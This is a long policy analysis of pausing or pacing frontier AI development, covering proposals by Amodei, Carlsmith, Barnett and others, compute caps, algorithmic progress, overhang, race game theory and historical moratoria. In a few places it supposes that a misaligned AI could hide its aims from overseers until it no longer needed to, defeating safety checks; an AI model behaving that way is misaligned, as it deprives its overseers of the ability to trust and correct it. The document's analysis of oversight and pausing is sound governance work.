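AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation because a treaty may come late. It defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A government has at least four ways to do this: a pause, minimum shares of compute for particular uses, a lag before developers may use new models for research, and a monthly limit on risk. Each would have different lasting effects after the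 government lifted it.

The only lasting effect of a pause by itself is what researchers learn during it. Reserving a minimum share of compute for safety research guarantees some learning, but reserving a share for customers does not. In Kokotajlo's example, 80% of compute must serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. If that rule ended, a company could switch the chips serving customers to research and multiply its research compute by up to five overnight. A lag can give safety researchers a head start with each new model if they are allowed to use it before capability researchers. A monthly limit on risk has a built-in exit condition, because developers may advance whenever their estimated risk is low enough. But it is hard to find somebody who can estimate the risk, and Gan's simulations showed that a company may spend a long time just below the limit.

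### An extra year or two

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't plan, deceive or attack computer systems well enough to be worth studying for those dangers. Amodei compares such research to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much better subjects, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be valuable. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for better operational practice, alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and longer testing.

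His September 2026 essay has a three-step plan. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as the finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, their governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

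Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, have had access to new Claude models since mid-October. The evaluators mainly observe and report, so this step makes a company's promises easier to check but doesn't establish when the company should stop or resume.

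According to Diario TI, Amodei's November essay goes further by proposing that companies be required to assess a new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds at which a company must show that its safety measures have kept up, but Amodei gives no values for them.

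The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay research by less than its full length. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model do what would have taken 45 days with the new one, so they lose 45 days. If the losses simply add up, it takes about eight generations of models to delay research by a year. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted, it takes 52. But Amodei would let developers use the new model for safety work during the wait. Safety researchers would then have a much better assistant than capability researchers for up to three months in every generation, which might matter more than the delay.

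Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to follow. It has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Those fixes will probably last, but the staff could return to their old jobs, and Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks that Amodei relies too much on competent management. On his reading, Amodei has to believe that operational excellence and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems but considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right about that, a company could use its extra year exactly as Amodei recommends and still be unprepared.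 Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had come to believe this.

| Proposal | What stops or slows | For how long | Work in the meantime | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Development of more advanced AI | No fixed limit, probably decades | Enhancing human intelligence | Enhanced researchers solve alignment |
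| Aguirre | Training and running systems above set limits | Indefinitely | Developing safer tools | A collective decision by humanity |
| Plan A | Runaway self-improvement, then all progress beyond expert level | About a decade, or longer if necessary | Alignment research, mostly by AI systems | Alignment is solved, with countries verifying each other's work |
| Amodei | The rate of progress, but not all training | An extra year or two | Alignment, security and testing | Safety measures match each threshold set by an agency |

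### One pause or a check at every level

Carlsmith would renew restraint at each new level of capability. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which people make a lot of progress on alignment, followed by the same race as before. Before moving to the next level, a developer would have to present a safety case, a documented argument that the next system will be safe enough. A neutral third party would decide whether to accept it. Carlsmith calls these approvals "greenlighting" and criticises plans that provide only for red lights.

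Several pauses can reduce risk more than one if what researchers learn during each pause doesn't help with later systems. Suppose that developers have four more steps to take on the way to superintelligence, and that each carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if they don't stop to prepare. The total risk is then 59%. If a pause lowers the risk of only the next step, from 20% to 5%, one pause lowers the total to 51%, while a pause before every step lowers it to 19%. If researchers instead learned during the first pause how to make all four steps this safe, that pause alone would lower the total to 19%.

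The choice therefore depends on how well safety methods carry over to stronger systems. In the main version of Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces every later hazard, which favours one early pause. Kokotajlo suspects that developers will have to halt several times, reconsider their methods and perhaps restart training with a different design. Some failures could also go unnoticed, because a misaligned system might understand its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needed to. If Kokotajlo is right, one successful pause would be poor evidence that the next system was safe.

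Carlsmith's approach is also more flexible than a fixed rule. If unapproved projects were catching up, the third party might lower its standards, since holding back careful developers for longer could let careless ones overtake them. This seems sensible, but it gives every developer a reason to exaggerate how close its rivals are, so the third party would need its own information about those rivals.

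Within one country, the arrangement would resemble the regulation of aircraft or medicines. Companies could keep their methods secret from each other, and the regulator would judge their safety cases without building any AI itself. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, but he sees a much harder problem between rival countries. If an American company had to show its most sensitive methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would expect China to learn them immediately. The information could speed up any secret project in either country and shorten the time for which a pause was safe.

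Carlsmith considers the option of sharing all the methods openly, which would avoid the need for a trusted judge, but he expects the leading country's security agencies to resist. Plan A takes roughly this approach, requiring companies to publish their research and treating catching up as desirable. Other possibilities are AI-assisted verification and a more neutral body, though nobody has shown that either would satisfy both sides. Countries could also agree to stop without any procedure for approving further development, which would avoid the problem of secrecy until one of them wanted to resume.

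### Is research on current systems worth protecting?

People who want a complete halt may answer Carlsmith that alignment research on anything like current AI is hopeless, or that it is likely to produce discoveries that make AI more capable. On this view, a pause that lets the research continue wastes the time and may bring the dangerous system closer. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 statement that Yudkowsky and Soares both believe humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability".

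Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is less pessimistic, but he told Reed (2026) that he expects a "phase shift" when AI becomes more capable than its human supervisors. All the evidence so far comes from systems still below human level in important respects, so it may not show which methods will keep working.

He gives the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind model. Developers had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, and later trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions properly but would write horribly racist poems. The developers could see what had gone wrong and change the training, but they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

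Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment that provides some evidence on the other side. AI agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

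This is an impressive result for automated safety research, but it doesn't answer pessimists about alignment. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Automated researchers seem to be very good at improving something people already know how to measure. Pessimists think no reliable measure of alignment exists yet, especially for a system that might be trying to deceive people.

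Carlsmith has two main replies to those who would abandon alignment research and wait for enhanced researchers. First, the enhanced researchers would probably have to experiment on real AI systems eventually, and they would then need the same precautions and approvals. Second, he doubts that a ban could last for decades. If a halt lasted five years and enhancement took fifteen, the halt would end before the new researchers had started work, whereas five years of ordinary alignment research might have achieved something. Waiting would look much more attractive if a halt could last for thirty years.

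A complete halt to training new frontier models would not stop all useful research. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans to use mathematical models and small experiments to study problems that appear only when AI exceeds human level. Proving that a method fails would also be useful, because developers could then abandon it. A treaty could permit this kind of work even if its members considered experiments on frontier systems too dangerous.

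Irving also distinguishes a long treaty from a pause of a few months just before developers train a very dangerous model. During a short pause, developers could move people and compute to safety work and might adopt a safer training method that was two to ten times slower. But competition would give them a strong reason to abandon that method as soon as the pause ended. Kokotajlo compares this slowdown to the cost of seat belts and airbags, without which a car is cheaper but unsafe. The effect of the pause would last only if the safer method remained compulsory or became efficient enough for companies to keep using it voluntarily.

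### Building the ability to pause before using it

Evaluators, inspection equipment and legal powers take time to develop, so a government that waits until it needs a pause may be unable to carry one out. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies made this argument in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories were asking for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, as Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

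In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy organisation, see three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that the option to slow down is a good way to address them. They don't think people have to be certain of all three, and they recommend "low-regret" preparations, which people would have little reason to regret if the danger turned out to be small.

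Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that a pause will be needed, and that in this case it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20%. Having the tools then lowers the overall risk by six percentage points, even though there is a 70% chance that nobody will use them. But the tools have to be ready in time. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, less than two and a half years after the letter. Signing it didn't commit anyone to slow down if the tools were late.

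Anthropic had made a similar request in June, arguing in *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Lawfare reports that, for Anthropic, a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic also said that a credible pause needs a trigger, a rule for lifting it and someone to adjudicate.

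In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, objects that Anthropic named these requirements without meeting them. He asks what alignment research would have to achieve before work resumed, how well people would need to understand a model's internals, and who would verify it. He calls a pause without such criteria "merely a deferral".

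He is right about a pause that starts without conditions. But he describes Anthropic as calling for a worldwide pause, when it asked for the option of one. People can develop that option before they settle every condition for using it. They can't leave the conditions until the end, however, because inspectors who only confirm that training has stopped need different equipment and access from inspectors who judge whether the next model is safe.

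Anthropic's text contains measurements that could be used to build a trigger. The company reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a session in an unhelpful direction, and its best model proposed a better next step in 64% of them. Because the sample included only moments when the human had chosen badly, the figure doesn't show that the model is generally a better researcher. A trigger would need a similar test on ordinary decisions, with a threshold agreed in advance. It would also need an outside judge, because in this comparison another copy of Claude decided which step was better.

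The day before Anthropic's text appeared, OpenAI gave a partial answer to the question of who should adjudicate. It said that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Policymakers and regulators increasingly use AI in their own research and analysis, and Hahn fears that this may gradually weaken the judgment they need to oversee it. A regulator could use a pause to train staff who can assess a safety case without relying on the developer's model to explain it.

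### What a law or treaty would have to contain

To pass the persistence test, a pause needs an exit condition that covers the next system as well as the current one. If Irving is right about the phase shift, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how the next ones will behave. A law could require developers to show why their safety methods should still work on the next system, and how they would detect a failure in time to stop. It should also specify what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. If the pause ends automatically on a set date, developers have little reason to produce good evidence, because they only have to wait. If it continues automatically, they have a reason to do the research, but a cautious or incompetent assessor could hold them back for too long. Regular public reviews, at which the assessor has to explain what is still missing, would reduce that danger.

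Whoever judges whether AI development may proceed needs the power to refuse and enough access to know when to refuse. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could provide the information, but the decision should be made by a body that neither sells AI nor depends on those companies for funding. A treaty would also have to settle in advance how much countries must reveal to each other about their methods before one of them may proceed.

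Gan's results suggest that a pause does little good unless people learn from it. The rules therefore need to protect safety research and guarantee it staff, compute and access to the strongest existing models. If the parties consider research on frontier models too dangerous, they should say what they will do instead and roughly how long it will take.

The rules also have to cover the period after the pause. A regulator could release stockpiled chips for training in stages, so that the industry doesn't make up all the lost time in a few months. It could keep requiring slower but safer training methods. It could also require a new safety case at the next level of capability, as Carlsmith recommends, so that it still has the authority to order another pause after the first one ends.

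Any of these rules could disappear if a government changed its mind or a treaty collapsed. Published safety methods would still be available, and so would the people who had learned to use them. A law or treaty should therefore make developers publish their safety results as they obtain them, leaving out details that would mainly help build a more dangerous system. If the pause ended early, every developer would at least resume work with the others' published safety results.

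## How long can a pause or a cap on capability hold?

A limit on AI training weakens over time even if no government changes its mind, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and rivals who never accepted the limit keep working. A rule that keeps developers from building a dangerous system this year may fail to do so in two years.

### What a fixed cap allows after two years

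Suppose a treaty caps every training run at *C* FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap achieves what would have taken

*C* × *g*^*t*

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at *C* FLOP, and better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap would be as capable as one that used *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP with the methods available when the treaty began. Researchers call this quantity effective compute. To keep capability where it was, the treaty's members would have to lower the cap to *C*/*g*^*t*.

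Estimates of *g* differ greatly. The most widely used is about 3, from Ho and colleagues (2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), their study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months puts *g* between about 1.8 and 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6. But *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's survey of these estimates, gives a much wider interval for the same study after an update to the data, from 1.5 to 64.

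Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6 by its main method, with intervals from 2 to 50 for different families of models. Its direct comparisons between individual models range from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but the paper describes that method as quite unreliable.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the author drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a *g* of 16, and an average using weights the author chose by judgment gives 60. The author expected a *g* of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

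The table applies these rates to a cap of 10^25 FLOP, roughly what Aguirre estimates it took to train GPT-4.

| Yearly factor (*g*) | Basis | Effective compute after two years | Cap needed to hold capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 9 × *C* | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 36 × *C* | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 100 × *C* | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
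| 16 | MIRI, median | 256 × *C* | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 3,600 × *C* | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

The two MIRI figures measure how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Matching an existing level is often easier than reaching a new one. For example, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI points out that this technique, called distillation, reduces the compute needed for old capabilities but doesn't let anyone go beyond the best existing model. So the high rates are relevant to a secret project trying to reproduce today's frontier on a few chips, but they probably exaggerate how fast developers under a worldwide cap would advance beyond that frontier.

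Carlsmith calculates that at the lower rate, with the compute needed halving every eight months, such a project with a tenth of the leading developers' compute would catch up in a little over two years if they paused, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If *g* were 10, those times would be one year and two years. Better chips also help anyone training in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. Together with a *g* of 3, this would make a forbidden model about fifteen times cheaper to train after two years.

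### Would a cap slow the research as well?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might also lower *g*. To find out by how much, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in two openly published models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each innovation, then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*).

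About half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. The team that invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used a single machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow this research dramatically.

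His method could underestimate the compute that research needs, because it leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which use a lot of compute. It could also overestimate it, because researchers who were short of compute would waste less. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the amount behind each one has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A cap at that level, which is 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025, might then slow research noticeably.

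Counting innovations also treats them all as equally important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to only two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs, so much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may result from developers using more compute each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gains between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930-fold, but at only about 2.6-fold, or roughly 9% a year, without the changes that depend on scale. If a cap prevented all the scale-dependent gains, effective compute would grow only 1.2-fold in two years, rather than 9-fold.

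This would be a strong reason to expect caps to work, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and that the results depend on extrapolating to 10^23. The survey also attributes much recent progress to better training data, since models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found in small-scale tests that methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. A cap would probably slow progress substantially without stopping it, but nobody knows yet whether two years under a cap would multiply effective compute by two or by a hundred.

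Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months. Carlsmith is more optimistic. He thinks a large coalition that controlled compute and tightened its limits as methods improved could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years. But he agrees that a pause lasting decades might fail because research is hard to restrict.

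Restricting research is much harder than restricting chips. Inspectors could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. Barnett notes that relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government might have trouble recruiting them for a secret project unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, monitoring the humans achieves little. Carlsmith adds that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody anywhere is doing forbidden research would itself be frightening.

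A cap also has to be imposed before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. The files of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and developers make many copies during ordinary training. Barnett says nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. A later cap would therefore have to cover small clusters of chips all over the world. He rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, like the discovery of better algorithms, as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a country that refuses inspections today could still agree to them later.

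### What happens when a pause ends

The overhang argument starts from the fact that a halt to training needn't stop companies from buying chips or researchers from improving methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about 5-fold a year. Suppose the compute available for a single run kept growing at this rate during a two-year pause, and methods became 3 times as efficient each year. The first run after the pause could then use 25 times as much compute with methods 9 times as efficient, giving it 225 times the effective compute of the last run before the pause.

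Without a pause, developers would have reached the same point in the same two years, but they would have built several generations of models on the way, and people could have found out what each one could do. After the pause, developers could skip those generations. Carlsmith lists this among the ways a pause could do harm, since society would have to cope with several years' progress at once.

There is decent evidence that methods do accumulate in this way. Epoch AI's survey compares GPT-3, from 2020, with the much newer gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same amount of compute to train but does substantially better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If most gains in efficiency depend on scale, a cap looks more durable but also more dangerous to lift. The end of a pause could then be even more abrupt, because developers would get those gains as soon as they were allowed to train larger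 models.

But the 225-fold jump is close to a worst case. Companies buy chips because they expect to profit from them, so they would presumably buy fewer during a long pause, though they would still need some to serve customers. New methods also have to work at full scale. The survey quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". After a pause, developers would have a backlog of untested ideas and might need months to find out which worked. Gan's model also showed that a faster recovery isn't necessarily more dangerous.

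If chip production also stopped, the first run after the pause in the example would have 9 times the effective compute of the last one before it, instead of 225 times. If capabilities research stopped but chip production continued, it would have 25 times as much. Chip production is also easier to stop than capabilities research. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and that they depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

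The main drawback of halting chip production is that ordinary AI services would gradually become scarcer and more expensive, because the same chips run existing models for customers. Chip companies, their investors and many users would resist. A compromise would be to let the factories keep working but send every new chip to monitored data centres. That would preserve the services and help inspectors, but the chips would still be available when the pause ended.

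### Spending a lead

A developer that slows down alone can do so safely only until a rival catches up. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". How long the rival takes depends on its speed and the size of the gap. A rival that is six months behind and advances half as fast as the leader did needs a year to reach the point where the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project expects catching up to take about a year. If spies or departing employees passed on the leader's methods, the rival would catch up sooner.

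If every developer races to build a lead that it plans to use for safety work later, none may get far ahead. A developer could instead leave the race and publish safety research for everyone to use. It would stop adding to the danger, but the others would keep racing.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, so both defect, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. If AI development works like this, an agreement to slow down lasts only as long as somebody enforces it.

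Carlsmith thinks the situation may be more hopeful. In his example with two countries, if your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world order. If the other country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the other country leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is only 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between those two.

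To compare the choices, we have to put values on the outcomes, and the values here are not Carlsmith's. Suppose extinction is worth 0, an order led by your country is worth 1, an order led by the other country is worth 0.6, and the one in between is worth 0.8. If only you race, your expected score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If only the other country races, it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If both race and each is equally likely to finish first, it is the average of those two scores, 0.37. If neither races, it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

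| | The other country races | The other country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You race | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| You hold back | 0.24 | 0.72 |

A government should race if the other country races and hold back if it holds back. If the other government sees its own position the same way, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both race and one in which neither does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each is tempted to chase a hare if he thinks the other will leave.

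Whether a pause holds therefore depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 37% chance that the other will. A government that announces that its rival is sure to cheat may bring about the race it predicts, because the rival may conclude that the government won't hold back either. Inspections and public commitments can help prevent a race by leading each side to expect restraint, even if nobody punishes violations.

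The case for holding back is stronger if both countries would finish their systems in a race and the danger from each system is independent of the other. The chance of surviving both would then be 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. If the other country raced, racing would score about 0.16 and holding back 0.24. Holding back would be better whatever the other country did.

A pause could therefore be decisive without producing any new discovery about alignment. In the example, a country would lose 0.13 by stopping while the other raced, and 0.22 by racing while the other held back. A pause that moved both countries from racing to holding back would reverse the incentive to race, which is one of the four trends that a measure might turn. The change could outlast the agreement, since neither government would gain by racing while it expected the other to hold back. But the 10% risk in the example depends on people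 using the slower pace to make AI safer. If the risk stayed at 50%, each country would score only 0.4 when both held back, and both would race again.

### When holding back isn't stable

The example also fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger. With the same values, a government that put the risk from its own AI below 28% would race even if it were sure the other would not. Carlsmith notes that a leader who dismisses the risk entirely may not want an agreement under which everyone slows down. Racing looks best to such a government, so it faces neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence about how dangerous AI is could then do more to stop the race than any promise from the other side.

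Hostility can turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government thinks that a world led by its rival would be as bad as extinction, and that a shared order would be half as good as leading the world itself. Racing then scores 0.25 against a country that races and 0.5 against one that holds back. Holding back scores 0 against a country that races and 0.45 against one that also holds back. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, but both would do better if they both held back (0.45 each) than if they both raced (0.25 each).

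More participants make the slow outcome harder to reach. If each of five rivals is independently 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is 33%, below the 37% you need. Within one country, the government can avoid this problem by making all its companies slow down together.

Secret research on algorithms may be the hardest problem. One country might be able to check that another has no large unregistered data centre, but not that it has no secret team working on better algorithms. Carlsmith worries that the race would then start again in algorithms alone. Each government would prefer that neither side did the research, but would do its own in secret because it expected the other to. If the pause later broke down, both would have better algorithms than when it began.

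### Agreements and threats

Proposals for enforcing restraint between countries range from voluntary inspection to open threats. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an arrangement they call "Off Switch and Halt". Countries would first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development if they decided to. At some point they would use it to halt frontier AI development worldwide until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think the halt could last decades.

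The off switch would be useful even to governments that doubt the danger, because the same monitoring would help them deal with terrorism and other threats. Major powers have also accepted intrusive inspections before. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But military data centres would be especially hard to inspect, because a country might refuse to open them even if it had nothing to hide.

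*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a less cooperative way to keep development slow, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Countries fear that a rival's AI could give it a decisive military advantage, so each threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to providing one. If the threats are credible, development stays slow without a treaty, and perhaps without much actual sabotage.

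This arrangement needs little trust, and Carlsmith thinks it could grow out of existing rivalries without being organised. He also thinks it looks dangerously unstable, because it would stop working if one country learned to defend its projects. Barnett and Scher explain that security at the projects has to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but poor enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere. They rate the risk of war as high under this arrangement and low under a coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgments about their preferred option and its competitors, so they aren't independent evidence, but a threat to damage another country's most valuable technology could plausibly lead to war.

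The two approaches overlap in practice, because a treaty also needs a way to respond to a country that expels the inspectors. Barnett thinks military force might be necessary in extreme cases. He expects that governments frightened enough to restrain their own companies would also be willing to act against other countries.

Both approaches rely on frontier AI needing large data centres that outsiders can find. This is true today, but better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, and developers are learning to spread a training run over many small sites. Under a treaty, countries could respond by monitoring smaller and smaller clusters, which would cost more and intrude further on privacy. Countries that relied on threats would find it harder to know whom to threaten. Barnett doubts that anyone will be able to recognise the point of no return before passing it, so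 he recommends tracking chips and developing monitoring equipment now, even if governments never decide on a halt.

### A pause that never ends

Some critics fear instead that a long pause would last longer than intended, and they often point to nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium, which turned into a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. The United States never banned new reactors, but its nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the requirements. Normal construction has not resumed in either country.

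AI could follow the same path, for reasons specific to AI. If developers have to prove that a system is safe, and the main worry is that a dangerous system would hide its intentions, they may never be able to satisfy the regulator. Overhang makes a pause harder to end, because the longer it lasts, the larger the jump in capability people expect afterward, and the more reluctant they become to lift it. Other groups, such as workers who fear for their jobs, could also come to depend on the pause and defend it after the original reason had gone. Bostrom similarly worries that a moratorium presented to the public as brief might become a ban in practice.

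Supporters of a global pause reply that people would lift it once there was a worldwide consensus that AI had become safe or that they should accept the risk. A pause without a fixed end date therefore need not be permanent. But if every major government has to agree to end it, any one of them can prolong it, including one that is behind in AI and wants more time. The reply is more convincing if the pause has a clear exit condition and a large majority can decide that it has been met.

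It is also hard to believe both that a pause will soon collapse and that it will last forever. A limit on compute alone would probably lose its effect within years or decades as methods improved. To make a pause permanent, governments would have to restrict research everywhere indefinitely, perhaps through a world government or something close to one. That makes a permanent ban less likely, but it also means one would probably involve far more surveillance than people had originally agreed to. Carlsmith is especially concerned about plans in which one country uses military dominance to impose restraint on the rest.

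A permanent ban that held would clearly be decisive as defined here, because it would stop capability from growing and the effect would last. It would prevent extinction by superintelligence, but it would also rule out good superintelligences, which might itself be an existential catastrophe. People who think extinction is nearly certain without a ban may find that loss acceptable.

The other dangers would continue as well. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk is only about 1% over a ten-year pause, but 63% over a thousand years. The 63% is not a forecast, because a civilisation without superintelligence might find other ways to reduce these dangers. But anyone who defends a permanent ban as the safe choice needs to explain how it would do so.

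Carlsmith's safeguards include a sunset clause, under which the restrictions lapse unless the members renew them. This would make it harder for a pause to become permanent through inertia, but if renewal had to be unanimous, any country that wanted to race could end the pause by refusing to renew it. Requiring only a large majority would reduce that danger, provided the outvoted countries still complied.

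## What did earlier moratoria on technology achieve?

People have held back dangerous technologies before, and enough time has passed to see what followed in five well-known cases. Biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. The nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in 1958, and the US government stopped paying for certain virus experiments in 2014. Nearly every country phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The important facts in each case are what people tried to slow, how long they slowed it, and what they did with the time.

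### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague worried that the new bacteria might endanger laboratory workers. Berg held off because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff would be safe. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* genes for resistance to an antibiotic. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop such experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards.

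The letter covered only part of genetics. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) lists two kinds of experiment that the letter asked scientists to defer: giving bacteria types of resistance that their species lacked, and joining animal virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. For other animal DNA, the letter only urged caution. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied.

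In February 1975, seven months after the letter, 150 scientists and some lawyers and journalists met for the conference at Asilomar, California. Most agreed that the work should go on under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research in the United States, issued those rules in mid-1976.

The rules set a level of physical and biological containment for each kind of experiment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Biological containment had three levels and relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, researchers had to use strains so weak that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At the highest, they also had to check this by feeding the bacteria to animals. Biologists had used the two-year pause to work out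 a safer way to do the experiments they had stopped.

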